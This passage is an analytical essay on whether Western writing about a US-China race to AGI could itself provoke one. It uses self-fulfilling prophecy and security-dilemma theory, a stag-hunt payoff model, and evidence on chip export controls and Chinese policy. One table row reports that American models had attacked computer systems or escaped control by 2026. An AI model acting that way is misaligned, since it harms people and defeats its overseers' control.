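Before 2020, observers wrote of an AI race between the United States, China, the European Union and Russia. Pomozova and Litvak acknowledge that by 2025 observers were writing about only the United States and China. In the 2023 Global AI Index, Russia came 19th for infrastructure and 39th for research, behind New Zealand. Pomozova and Litvak add that Russian specialists are better than such rankings suggest, especially in military work. Dubow (2023), in an opinion piece for The Moscow Times, attributes much of the gap to the invasion of Ukraine, after which skilled people left, money for investment ran short, and sanctions cut Russia off from the chips that AI needs.

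This position may explain why the cover reading is less common among Russian authors. A Chinese critic can say that Americans invoke AI safety to justify keeping chips from China. Western governments stopped sales of advanced chips to Russia because of the war in Ukraine, and they gave that as the reason. They didn't need a safety argument, so a Russian who objects to the sanctions has no reason to discuss Amodei's writing.

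It may also explain the preoccupation with dependence. A country with no prospect of winning the race is more likely to ask whether the winner will still sell to it, and on what terms, than what the winner gets. Ilyinsky's *Artificial Intelligence and New Geopolitics* (2026) treats the rivalry between America and China as background and compares Russia's strategy with those of India and Brazil. Those are more modest comparisons than the Russian president's earlier talk of ruling the world would suggest. Pomozova and Litvak set a similar goal of doing enough research at home to avoid depending on others.

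But Russia's weakness is only part of the explanation. Puranen and Kukkola show that Russian strategists already saw information as territory the state must defend, and AI fitted easily into that belief. Putin might have been just as interested in sovereign models if Russia had been level with China.

Like China, Russia would gain if the leaders in AI slowed down. Yet in his November speech Putin neither welcomed Amodei's proposal nor repeated his warnings about loss of control. Perhaps he thinks no American company will really slow down. He may also suspect that rules written to restrain the leaders would also apply to Russia.

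## How could writing about a race help to cause one?

China's leaders don't appear to be racing to AGI, so Western essays that describe two governments competing to build it first are at best half right so far. The essays could still come true, because governments act on what they believe about each other. Several critics fear that such writing will help cause the race it describes. They rely on two older ideas, the self-fulfilling prophecy from sociology and the security dilemma from international relations.

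### A run on a sound bank

Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, defined the term as a false belief about a situation that leads people to behave in a way that makes the belief true. His example is an invented American bank in 1932. The bank is sound, but one Wednesday factory workers queue to withdraw their savings because of a rumour that it is about to fail. The queue frightens other depositors, the bank can't pay all of them at once, and by the end of Thursday it has failed.

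Merton, an American sociologist, thought a war could start in the same way. Officials of two countries believe that war between them is inevitable. Each side answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones of its own, stockpiles grow, and the expectation of war helps to cause it. Afterwards, whoever predicted the war can cite it as proof that they were right. If China began a crash programme to build AGI next year, writers who had warned of one would seem to have been right, even if their warnings had helped to cause it.

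A prediction that comes true isn't necessarily self-fulfilling, however. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, breaks the process into three steps, which in this case would be:

1. Americans believe that China is racing to AGI.
2. The United States therefore acts, for example by starting a huge AGI project of its own.
3. Because of what the United States did, China starts to race.

The third step requires that China would have behaved differently if Americans had believed something else. If China would have raced anyway, the prediction was simply correct. Biggs adds that at least some of the people involved must mistakenly think the belief only reflected the facts.

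He also relaxes Merton's condition that the belief must be false at the start. Police who attack an unruly crowd because they think it is violent will probably provoke a fight, but it may make little sense to ask whether the crowd was peaceful beforehand. Similarly, China may have no settled intention on AGI that an American forecaster could be right or wrong about.

Sensible people can act on weak evidence if waiting seems dangerous. A depositor who doubts his bank may empty his account because he loses very little if the bank is sound and would lose all his money if he left it there and the bank failed. Aschenbrenner makes a similar case for racing. If a lead of a few months could decide everything, waiting for proof that China is racing looks reckless.

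A prophecy can also change people's behaviour so much that it fails to come true, which Merton called a "suicidal prophecy". *AI 2027* could become one if both governments took its first ending seriously and slowed down.

### Hunters who don't trust one another

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) shows how two governments that only want to be safe can end up arming against each other. The security dilemma is that many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a strong navy to keep its shipping lanes open. But that navy could also seize Germany's colonies and cut off its trade, so it threatened Germany whatever the British intended.

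Jervis, an American political scientist, begins with the philosopher Rousseau's story of a stag hunt. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch the stag and eat well, but if one runs after a rabbit, he gets the rabbit and the others get nothing. Every hunter would rather have the stag, but one who doubts the others should go for a rabbit before they do. Voicing that doubt makes things worse, because the others become more afraid that he will leave and so more likely to leave themselves, which makes his doubt more reasonable. An essay announcing that the other side is about to race voices the same kind of suspicion in public.

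Governments also misread objections to their own precautions. In 1949, US Secretary of State Dean Acheson told the Senate that the treaty creating NATO was aimed only at armed aggression. Senator Tom Connally compared it to a law against burglary, which only burglars need to fear. On that view, a Soviet complaint about NATO proved that the Soviet Union was planning an attack. An American who sees chip controls only as a precaution against reckless AI could likewise take Chinese complaints as a sign of bad intentions.

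Jervis also warns against mistaking an aggressive rival for a frightened one. In the 1930s, British leaders who knew how fear had contributed to the First World War treated Hitler as an insecure man with limited grievances. Leaders who understand the security dilemma still have to work out which kind of rival they face.

### From navies to AI

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), the Cambridge researchers Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh applied this kind of reasoning to AI six years before *Situational Awareness*. They discussed the risks of an actual race and the risks of merely describing AI development as one, such as cutting corners on safety and a greater chance of conflict. They thought the rhetoric had some basis, since companies were competing for a small number of researchers and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI. But they looked for other ways to describe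 the same developments that would encourage cooperation.

Others soon made similar arguments. Hagendorff (2019), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, wrote that a race, "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality", makes safety precautions and cooperation less likely, though he believed a real one had already begun. *Killer Apps* (2019), an article from the Washington think tank CNAS, said that the idea of an AI arms race was a mistaken view of the risks and created new ones.

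*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) treated AI companies much as Jervis treated states. They are more likely to cooperate on safety if none of them gains much by abandoning cooperation and all of them lose heavily when everyone does. Among other things, the paper suggested correcting harmful misconceptions about AI development. Merton would have doubted that this could achieve much, because he thought a vicious circle ends only when people give up the belief that started it, and that they rarely do so just because someone tells them the truth.

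Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) give the most detailed recent version of this argument in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They argue that only Washington seems to be promoting the story of a race to superintelligence, and that this story could push Beijing into one. The United States might then lose the race, provoke a war that could turn nuclear, or build an AI that nobody can control. They also quote Ó hÉigeartaigh's more recent view that the story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

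Much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry. Rendall and colleagues, citing the political scientist Jack Snyder, compare it with past cases in which groups with inside information and a narrow interest in competition exaggerated foreign threats. If the comparison holds, an AI arms race isn't inevitable, because some of the pressure for it comes from domestic groups rather than from the rivalry between the two countries. Rendall and colleagues suggest that some of the people lobbying believe what they say. Biggs likewise observes that the most convincing advocates of self-fulfilling prophecies are often sincere.

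### A game with two states

A simple game with invented payoffs illustrates how a change of belief can start a race. Two states each choose whether to race to AGI or hold back, without knowing what the other will do. Each state gets 4 if both hold back, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while the other races. These outcomes are ranked in the same order as in the stag hunt.

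Let *p* be the chance, in the opinion of one state's leaders, that the rival will race. The value they can expect from each choice is:

- Restraint: 4 × (1 − *p*) + 0 × *p* = 4 − 4*p*
- Racing: 3 × (1 − *p*) + 2 × *p* = 3 − *p*

Restraint is better only if *p* is below 1/3. Suppose the leaders start at 0.25. Restraint is then worth 3 and racing 2.75, so they restrain. After reading an essay, they decide that *p* is 0.40. Restraint is now worth 2.4 and racing 2.6, so they race, although the rival has done nothing new. When the rival notices, it has good reason to race as well. Both states can then say that their suspicions were justified, but each ends up with 2 when it could have had 4.

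An essay has this effect only on leaders who were already close to the threshold. Leaders who moved from 0.05 to 0.20, a change of the same size, would still choose restraint.

The threshold depends on how badly a state suffers if it restrains alone. Jervis thought fear of this drives the security dilemma more than anything else. If restraining alone is worth 1 instead of 0, the threshold rises from 1/3 to 1/2, and leaders who put the chance that their rival will race at 0.40 still restrain. A state that can survive being cheated can also wait to see what its rival does. In the American debate over whether to build a hydrogen bomb, opponents of a crash programme thought the country had enough margin to survive a Soviet lead. Supporters thought that if the Soviet Union got the bomb first, catastrophe was "all but certain". A forecast that AGI will arrive within two years, and that a few months'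 lead will decide the outcome, makes waiting look much more dangerous.

### When beliefs about AI change the game

So far the essay has changed only what the leaders think of their rival. It can also change what they think AI will do, and therefore how much they value each outcome.

| Outcome for one state | Original values | If racing alone brings a decisive advantage | If racing leads to loss of control |
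|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| It races alone | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| It alone restrains | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Restraint is better | if *p* is below 1/3 | never | if *p* is below 1 |

Suppose the leaders come to believe in a decisive advantage, so that racing alone is worth 5. The expected value of racing is now 5 − 3*p*, which is higher than the 4 − 4*p* from restraint for any *p*. They should race even if they are certain that the rival won't. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Sheehan uses that term for the two countries' wider competition, and Capri (2026), in *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?*, uses it for military AI. If they are right, both sides already have enough reason to race, so an essay can't start a race by making the rival look more dangerous, only by convincing leaders of the decisive advantage in the first place.

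Arguments that racing would not bring a decisive advantage have the opposite effect. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and his co-authors cite, thinks that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against a rival with superintelligence. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025) notes that the United States had the atomic bomb to itself for just four years, and that the arms race that followed brought it closer to destruction than ever before. Leaders persuaded by such arguments might again value racing alone at about 3, and *p* would then matter again.

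Now suppose the leaders believe that whoever races will probably lose control of what they build. The value of racing alone falls to 1, and any outcome in which the rival races is worth −1, because an uncontrolled superintelligence would not stay within one country's borders. If *p* is the probability that the rival races, restraint is worth 4 − 5*p* and racing is worth 1 − 2*p*. Restraint is better unless the rival is certain to race, when the two are equal. Katja Grace made the more general point in TIME in 2023 that AI differs from an ordinary arms race.

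This result assumes that the leaders consider a disaster equally bad whether or not they raced. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang doubt that officials would agree. They recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", and fear that officials might accept a large risk of losing control rather than fall behind. In the game, such officials might value restraining alone at −2, below the −1 for a disaster after both sides raced. Restraint is then better only if *p* is below 3/4.

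### One essay, opposite effects

The beliefs in the last two columns of the table come from the dominance doctrine and the extinction doctrine, as described in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025). People who hold either doctrine expect AI to improve very quickly. The two groups disagree about whether its makers will be able to control it, so the same forecast can be used to argue for a race or for a halt.

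Most of the race essays contain both ideas, so a reader may conclude that a decisive advantage and a loss of control are equally likely. The reader's choice then depends again on a guess about the rival. With the numbers in the table, that reader should show restraint if *p* is below 1/2 and race if it is above. A reader who finds one idea much more convincing than the other will hardly need to consider *p*.

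Authors can't control which idea a reader takes away. In the game, people who know *AI 2027* only from AI Era's summary, which leaves out the contest with China, have reason to hold back, while those who know *Situational Awareness* only from Kolonin's article have reason to race.

Even a warning solely about loss of control can encourage a race. To explain why a machine might overpower humanity, an author has to persuade the reader that it would be enormously powerful. A general who accepts this, but trusts his own engineers to keep the machine obedient, has a reason to want his country to build it first.

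Aschenbrenner reconciles the two ideas by arguing that a lead would give the United States time to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes China would not go to war to stop an American superintelligence, and that Washington would care enough about safety to use the time for it. They think the Trump administration has shown little sign of caring that much.

### How a text reaches a rival government

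An American essay could affect Chinese policy in two ways. In the direct one, Chinese officials or their advisers read the essay. They may accept its claim that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage and decide that China needs it too. Or they may think superintelligence is nonsense but conclude that Americans believe in it and will race. In the game, the first reaction changes the value of racing alone, and the second raises *p*.

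On the indirect route, the essay changes what the author's own government does, and China responds to that, even if nobody in Beijing has read the essay. *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner, 2024), published two months after *Situational Awareness*, describes how AI laboratories and their investors increasingly presented AI as a contest that one side must lose. According to Werner, this language wins support from the American government but also gives China a reason to join a dangerous race. *AI and the Logic of Arms Racing* (2026), a thesis from the University of Chicago, likewise argues that talk of an arms race affects budgets, military planning and industrial policy.

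In 2024, for instance, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. If Congress had funded it, Beijing would have had to respond to the programme, regardless of who had inspired it. Whether either route has changed Chinese policy is a separate question of fact.

Biggs draws a similar distinction for self-fulfilling prophecies in general. A weak student may fail because he accepts his teacher's low opinion of him. But a prisoner under torture may confess to a crime he knows he didn't commit, because his interrogators punish him for denying it.

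Removing or softening hostile passages can weaken the direct route without weakening the indirect one. When Wallstreetcn cut Amodei's remarks about the Communist Party from its translation, its readers saw less of his hostility. But if Washington adopts the chip controls he asks for, they will affect Chinese companies whether or not anyone in China has read his reasons. Similarly, an American author who writes more tactfully about China may offend fewer Chinese readers and still help to start a race by persuading Congress.

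### Do governments respond to essays or to budgets?

One objection is that serious governments pay attention to what their rivals can do and how much they spend, not to what essayists write. China can count American data centres and knows which chips it may not buy. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two AI races, one among companies and one between the superpowers, and thinks only money and physical limits hold them back. If that is right, better essays would change very little.

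A government's rhetoric can also differ from its spending and policy. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz (2018) asked how closely the American military's investment in AI matched its statements about the technology's importance. Rendall and colleagues point out that Washington has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by letting Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A Chinese analyst who relied on American rhetoric would have expected a much stricter policy.

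Research on real bank runs also supports the objection. Biggs found clear evidence that a panic could make a sound American bank suspend withdrawals for a time, but little evidence that panics often destroyed sound banks. Large depositors knew more about a bank's finances and kept their confidence in it. A government with an intelligence service is more like a large depositor than like a factory worker who has heard a rumour.

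But good information is harder to get about a rival's AI than about a bank. Rendall and his co-authors note that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise. Even a government that knows the exact size of a foreign data centre has to guess its purpose, since the same chips can run a shopping assistant or help design a weapon. In RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), some contributors think this uncertain period before AGI may be more dangerous than the race itself.

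People interpret ambiguous evidence according to what they already believe, and essays can influence those beliefs. Jervis gives the example of Britain and France after the First World War. Both watched the same Germany, but the French saw a greater threat and kept a larger army. Merton noticed that people also judge the same conduct differently depending on who does it, and illustrated this with a mock grammar lesson: "I am firm, Thou art obstinate, He is pigheaded." Amodei, for example, judges an American lead and a Chinese one in opposite ways. Chinese officials who have read that he hopes to widen the gap will find it harder to believe that the next chip control is a limited military precaution.

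On this view, essays play a smaller part than some critics of race writing suggest. They can affect how a government interprets an ambiguous act, but they matter less when the act is clear. If the United States started a Manhattan Project for AGI, officials in Beijing would not need an essay to understand it, though an essay might have helped persuade Congress to fund it.

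## Has Western race writing changed what China does?

The idea of an AI race has changed Chinese policy mainly by changing American policy. American officials who thought computing power would decide who led in AI cut China off from advanced chips in October 2022. China responded by pushing harder to make its own chips and by restricting exports of minerals that foreign chipmakers need. The best-known essays on the race came out later, so they didn't start this dispute. There is no good public evidence that they have made China race to AGI, either directly or through American policy.

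### What would count as evidence

Most of the people involved had several reasons for what they did, which makes influence hard to prove. Four kinds of evidence would help:

- The order of events. An essay can't have caused a policy that is older than the essay.
- Traces in documents. If a Chinese plan cited an essay or used its distinctive ideas, somebody involved in drafting it had probably read the essay or a summary. A mere reply is weaker evidence, because a ministry can answer an essay without changing any policy.
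- Movements of money and chips. A government that had decided to race would concentrate both, and it would struggle to hide that from the companies that lost them.
- A comparison with what would have happened anyway. Nobody can rerun 2024 without *Situational Awareness*, but one can ask whether a change had already begun, or whether something else would have been enough to cause it.

### The chip controls came first

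The order of events already rules out some of the stronger claims about the essays.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2017 | China's State Council publishes a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 |
| 2017 to 2021 | The first Trump administration restricts Huawei and blocks sales of the most advanced chipmaking machines to China |
| October 2022 | The Biden administration restricts exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment |
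| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| June 2024 | Aschenbrenner publishes *Situational Awareness* |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek releases its R1 model |
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo and colleagues publish *AI 2027* |
| December 2025 | The Trump administration decides to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China |

Ben Buchanan, an AI adviser in the Biden White House, describes the origin of the controls in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview from late 2025. In 2020 Dario Amodei and colleagues who later founded Anthropic published a paper on scaling laws, the regular way AI improves with more computing power. Buchanan says the paper gave mathematical support to what only a few people had suspected. OpenAI's GPT-3, released that May, gave him more evidence. He and a handful of like-minded officials joined the White House in 2021 and spent two years getting the controls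 through the bureaucracy.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in September 2022 that the United States must keep "as large a lead as possible" in certain technologies. He recalls the same conviction in The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026), saying his team already expected AI to transform "basically everything" and thought computing power was central to it. They therefore wanted to hold China back by more than one generation of chips. Amodei's technical paper may have changed China's situation more than any of his essays did.

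Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a history published in spring 2026, points to earlier groundwork by others, including a national commission on AI that Eric Schmidt chaired. In 2021, four years before he co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, the commission warned that China's progress "should concern all Americans" and asked for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. Jason Matheny, who had researched threats to human survival at Oxford, worked for the commission and later in the White House. Several other officials came from CSET, the research centre at Georgetown. Transformer discloses that its main funder, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, also paid for CSET's work.

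One of the ideas behind the controls began as a safety proposal. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst, writes in The Cairo Review that it came from researchers who wanted to limit access to computing hardware to prevent misuse of advanced AI. He says this general worry about misuse became a worry about China in particular during 2021 and 2022. His account gives some support to Chinese critics such as Xiao Qian, who fear that safety rules end up as tools of exclusion. The original worry could still have been justified, and Triolo accepts that people may have been right to worry about terrorists.

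### Did those officials expect a race to AGI?

Transformer attributes the chip controls partly to the belief that the first country to build AGI will dominate the rest, which is different from believing that computing power matters. Buchanan disagrees, at least about how the policy was justified. He says it didn't "need AGI assumptions", because the same chips help to design nuclear weapons and break codes, which were the uses officials cited.

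Buchanan's argument shows that a person could support the controls without expecting AGI, but the people who pushed for them may still have expected it. According to The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy*, Sullivan held a planning exercise in 2022 on how an AI arms race with China might go, and the possible outcomes included trade wars, real wars and the arrival of AGI.

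But Transformer's own chronology suggests that AGI was not yet the main concern. Transformer says the ideas of short timelines, sudden take-off and decisive advantage became popular among American policymakers after ChatGPT, which came out a month after the controls. Those ideas are more likely to have influenced the several later rounds in which the administration tightened the rules.

Officials within the administration also disagreed. WIRED's *Inside the Biden Administration’s Gamble to Freeze China’s AI Future* reports that the White House wanted to restrict more items than the Commerce Department did. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, later called trying to hold China back "a fool's errand" and described the controls as speed bumps. If she had expected the first country with AGI to win permanently, she would probably have wanted controls that did more than slow China down.

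All these recollections date from after AI's importance had become obvious. Buchanan and Sullivan are also defending their own record, so both have reason to remember their foresight as clearer than it was. But the speech in September 2022 and the controls a month later show that they acted on something like the beliefs they describe.

### What the essays added in Washington

By the end of Biden's term, his officials were using much stronger language. Three days before leaving office, Sullivan warned Axios that the next few years would decide whether AI led to catastrophe, and whether China or America prevailed. He probably didn't take this view from any one essay. In a mid-2025 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*, he says he met the heads of all the leading AI companies, along with sceptics, investors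 and academics. He treated powerful AI within a couple of years as a real possibility to plan for, but not a certainty.

Sullivan also read *AI 2027*, shared it "extremely broadly" and phoned people to ask how accurate it was. Some technologists told him it was entirely credible, and others said it was less so. This is the best evidence that one of the race texts reached someone who had shaped policy towards China. But *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, after Sullivan had left the White House in January.

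The clearest candidate for an essay's influence on American policy is a congressional commission's proposal of a Manhattan Project for AGI, which came five months after Aschenbrenner proposed something similar in June 2024. Katzke and Futerman mention both proposals in *The Manhattan Trap* (January 2025), which argues that a race to superintelligence would defeat its own purpose. But they judged that this kind of thinking had "not yet significantly influenced" American military and industrial policy. Most politicians still wanted a general technological lead over China, as they had before. Biden's last export controls, including limits on high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory that AI chips need), continued what his officials had begun in 2022.

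After Donald Trump returned to office, he kept the word "race" but changed its meaning. His adviser Sriram Krishnan dismissed talk of imminent AGI as harmful and said events had all but disproved it. David Sacks, then in charge of AI policy at the White House, said winning meant that the world would run on American technology instead of Chinese. As Transformer points out, if AGI isn't the finish line, there is less reason to keep chips from China. Wanting the world to depend on American chips is also a reason to sell them. Washington therefore moved away from Aschenbrenner's advice on chip exports, the policy that matters most to China, in the year after his essay became famous.

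### What the controls changed in China

Chinese scholars describe American policy as a decade of growing pressure in which the essays play little part. Cai Cuihong, a professor of American studies at Fudan University, gave a detailed account in August 2026 in Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026). Cai divides the pressure into three stages:

1. The first Trump administration tried to stop particular companies, above all Huawei, from getting American technology.
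2. The Biden administration looked for whatever sets the limit on a country's AI, and restricted chips, chipmaking equipment, software and memory. It called this a "small yard" with a "high fence", but Cai says the yard kept growing.
3. The second Trump administration also competes over whose chips, models and standards the rest of the world will use.

In Cai's view, all three administrations acted on the belief that China was America's most important competitor in AI. That belief would explain their actions whether or not anyone in Washington expected AGI.

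China's clearest response was to retaliate by restricting exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. Sullivan considered this reaction cautious and manageable. In spring 2024 Xi told Biden by telephone that he would not "sit back and watch" if the United States kept holding back China's technology, according to a WIRED article quoted in Slashdot's *Who's Winning America's 'Tech War' With China?*. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) describes a cycle in which China restricted American access to more and more minerals. The later restrictions are harder to attribute to the chip controls alone, because by then Trump had also threatened China with 145% tariffs.

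The research firm Rhodium Group calls the process a "snowball effect" in *The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, and expects a cornered China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly around Taiwan. This resembles the spiral in the security dilemma, though here each side is reacting to the other's actions and would be alarmed by them even if it had read no essays about the race.

The 2022 controls also gave China a stronger reason to make its own chips. Jordan Schneider, who runs ChinaTalk, told Buchanan that exports of chipmaking equipment to China had doubled after the controls began. Chinese factories were probably buying what they could while it was still legal. But self-reliance was already Chinese policy before the controls, and the attack on Huawei had already shown Chinese companies that Washington could cut them off.

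Cai doesn't think such pressure necessarily helps China: a "forcing effect is possible, but it is not automatic". In Cai's account, costs rise first, domestic substitutes come later, and a leap in ability comes only after a long time, if at all. If companies and local governments merely duplicate one another's projects, the pressure could make the technological gap permanent. Cai is more cautious than Chinese commentators who say sanctions only make the country stronger.

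Cai and Sullivan disagree about whether the controls worked. Sullivan says Beijing wants them removed "because they are effective", but this is a weak argument, since people also complain about measures that hurt them without achieving their aim. Cai says the controls failed to stop Chinese models from approaching the frontier, and cites Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, though Moonshot admits that it still trails the best American models. Both could be right if the controls slowed Chinese companies without stopping them.

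The chip shortage has also influenced what Chinese developers try to do. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Transformer that they are "racing along other axes of progress", namely efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines. He attributes this to limits on the industry and Beijing's priorities. If so, the controls may have made China less likely to copy the American approach to AGI, which depends on enormous data centres.

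### Looking for the essays in Chinese policy

If Chinese leaders had adopted the race message from the essays, some of it would probably appear in the plans officials follow, but no public plan is known to cite any of the essays. The AI+ plan doesn't mention AGI, and the Five-Year Plan mentions it in one cautious clause. When China's main economic planning agency explained AI to readers of *People's Daily*, it compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which countries competed fiercely over but which didn't give their inventors permanent control of the world.

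*Qiushi*'s November 2026 warning about human survival resembled the Western essays, but it was about losing control of AI, a worry Chinese scientists had voiced before the essays appeared. Officials have also responded to the essays' calls for chip controls. No Chinese official is on public record saying that China must reach AGI first because the winner will take everything.

Triolo is confident that officials in Beijing know about the idea of decisive advantage but doubts they have thought through its implications. He doesn't say how he knows. If he is right, the idea has reached the relevant officials, a necessary step on the direct route, but they have not yet acted on it.

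American race talk may also influence China directly by weakening the people there who want to slow down, rather than by converting officials to the race. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant at one meeting remarked that this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. The mechanism is plausible, but Transformer reports only one remark, and the speaker was reacting to a government document, which carries far more weight than an essay.

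### The awakening that *AI 2027* predicted

*AI 2027* offers an unusually clear test because it gives a date. In the story, China's leader fully commits to AGI in mid-2026, after years of avoiding such a push. He nationalises AI research, and the country's best researchers start working together under one leading company. The state builds a huge data centre beside the Tianwan nuclear power station, and almost half of China's AI computing power soon serves the joint project.

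No such centralization was visible by the end of 2026. In the spring, slightly before the predicted date, Transformer found "no concerted move by the government to centralize compute", and later events fit that finding, with Zhipu, Tencent and Alibaba remaining rivals. Zhipu's large cluster and the state's stake in DeepSeek give China a few elements of such a project. But taking half the country's AI chips for one project would have left the other companies desperately short, and observers would have noticed.

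A smaller secret programme remains possible, and the forecast could still come true later than predicted. But even if the awakening had come on time, it would not have shown that race writing caused it. In the story, China's leaders act because they see their country falling behind, not because they have read an alarming forecast. If a real awakening came, researchers would still have to work out whether China's leaders were reacting to American writing about AI or to American AI systems.

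### Was the race a Western fiction?

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the 2018 paper on race rhetoric, argues that people connected with the United States almost entirely created the story of a contest for superintelligence and lasting dominance. He calls the story dangerous because it could come true. An article in Transformer reaches the same conclusion, but it draws on a paper its author co-wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so it isn't independent support.

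The fiction he describes concerns China's behaviour, not AI's potential. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he accepts that AI could at some point let the leading country keep its advantage indefinitely. He therefore shares one of Aschenbrenner's most important assumptions but denies that China is acting on it.

Some early American claims about China were careless or worse. According to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official concluded that the claim was a sales pitch.

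The journalist Garrison Lovely found a similar gap between claim and evidence in the congressional commission's report of November 2024. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Lovely read the report for Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* and found nothing in its 793 pages or 344 endnotes to support the statement. The report mentions AGI only where it recommends that America race to build it. Lovely compares this to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than the United States. In fact, the Soviet Union had four and the United States had dozens.

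Lovely thinks the commission's failure to find evidence that China was racing is itself fairly convincing evidence that it wasn't. But he also complains that the report is sloppy and refers repeatedly to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed. That weakens his argument, because careless commissioners could have missed the evidence. His stronger point is that the commission called for a national crash programme without the evidence needed to justify one.

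"Fiction" is too strong a word for the whole rivalry. American fears of losing to China in AI began with a real Chinese document, the State Council's 2017 plan to lead the world by 2030. Lovely is right that the plan set ordinary industrial goals, such as an AI industry worth one trillion yuan, and doesn't describe a superintelligence. But the plan is dated evidence of what China's leaders wanted in late 2024, because almost everyone's view of AI had changed in between. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) also suggests that the story of the rivalry has broader origins. It concludes that people in policy mostly adopted the story because AI has both civilian and military uses and so looked vital to national security, which an official can believe without any theory of AGI.

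Some parts of the story have also become more accurate since 2024. The table lists the main changes in China, along with causes that don't depend on anyone there having read Western writing about the race.

| Change in China | Other likely causes |
|---|---|
| Investors give AI companies far more money | DeepSeek's success in January 2025 showed that Chinese models could compete |
| Zhipu and Tencent work on recursive self-improvement | Automating research saves labour, and American rivals were already doing it |
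| Officials warn about AI that attacks computer systems or escapes control | American models had done some of these things by summer 2026 |
| The state backs domestic chips | Washington had restricted Huawei, then chips and equipment |

The essays may still have had some influence. An engineer at Zhipu may well have read *Situational Awareness* and been inspired by it. But the essays won attention because AI was improving quickly, and that improvement would have attracted Chinese companies and worried Chinese officials even without the essays. A year after Aschenbrenner's essay, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) observed in *Against racing to AGI* that race rhetoric had grown, but they still didn't think a race to AGI was under way. If rhetoric alone could start a race quickly, there should have been more sign of one by then.

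### Why didn't China rush to buy the H200?

China's response to Washington's offer of better chips is the best recent test of its intentions. In December 2025 the Trump administration decided to allow conditional sales of the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip that American rules had kept from China. Sullivan was appalled. He told The Wire China that China's biggest difficulty in advanced AI is a shortage of computing power, and that "we're essentially solving China's problem for it".

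China's government discouraged and delayed chip imports, apparently to protect the market for Huawei's chips. It did so although Chinese companies were short of good hardware. DeepSeek's chief executive had complained that "money has never been the problem for us" and that the problem was bans on advanced chips, according to Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund, who quoted him in a debate covered by IT Brief New Zealand. A government that put the race to AGI above everything else would have bought as many foreign chips as it could.

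The choice makes sense for a country that expects to compete in AI for decades, because Huawei needs customers to improve and loses a sale whenever a Chinese company buys a foreign chip. But a better Huawei chip in 2030 would come too late for a country that expects AGI within two years and thinks the first to build it wins.

China may have had other reasons to discourage chip imports. In April 2025 the United States banned sales to China of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to satisfy the earlier rules, so Chinese officials knew that a permitted chip could be banned within months. Modern Diplomacy's *The Power of the AI Chip* (2026) notes that permission to sell the H200 also comes with a history of caveats that makes American leverage obvious. Even a government that badly wanted AGI might refuse to build its programme on a supply the United States could cut off. Chinese companies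 could also train models on foreign hardware abroad, which made it easier to do without the chips at home, and the government discouraged imports without banning them.

The H200 case is therefore strong evidence against an all-out Chinese race to AGI over the next year or two, but only weak evidence against a slower and more self-sufficient one. It also shows that the American controls may have a lasting effect. Sacks had argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to develop its own. After several years of restrictions, Beijing had good reason to prefer Chinese chips, and relaxing one rule didn't restore its trust.

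The American decision is just as hard to reconcile with the race essays. In the winter of 2025 to 2026, the United States offered China the chips that Aschenbrenner and Amodei thought might decide the future, and China hesitated to take them.

### How strong is the evidence for each route?

The indirect route has several links, and the evidence gets weaker towards the end.

| Claim | Strength of the evidence |
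|---|---|
| Ideas about AI and computing power helped to produce the 2022 controls | Strong, because the officials responsible say so and acted accordingly at the time |
| Expectations of AGI and decisive advantage also helped | Moderate, and better for the later controls than for those of 2022 |
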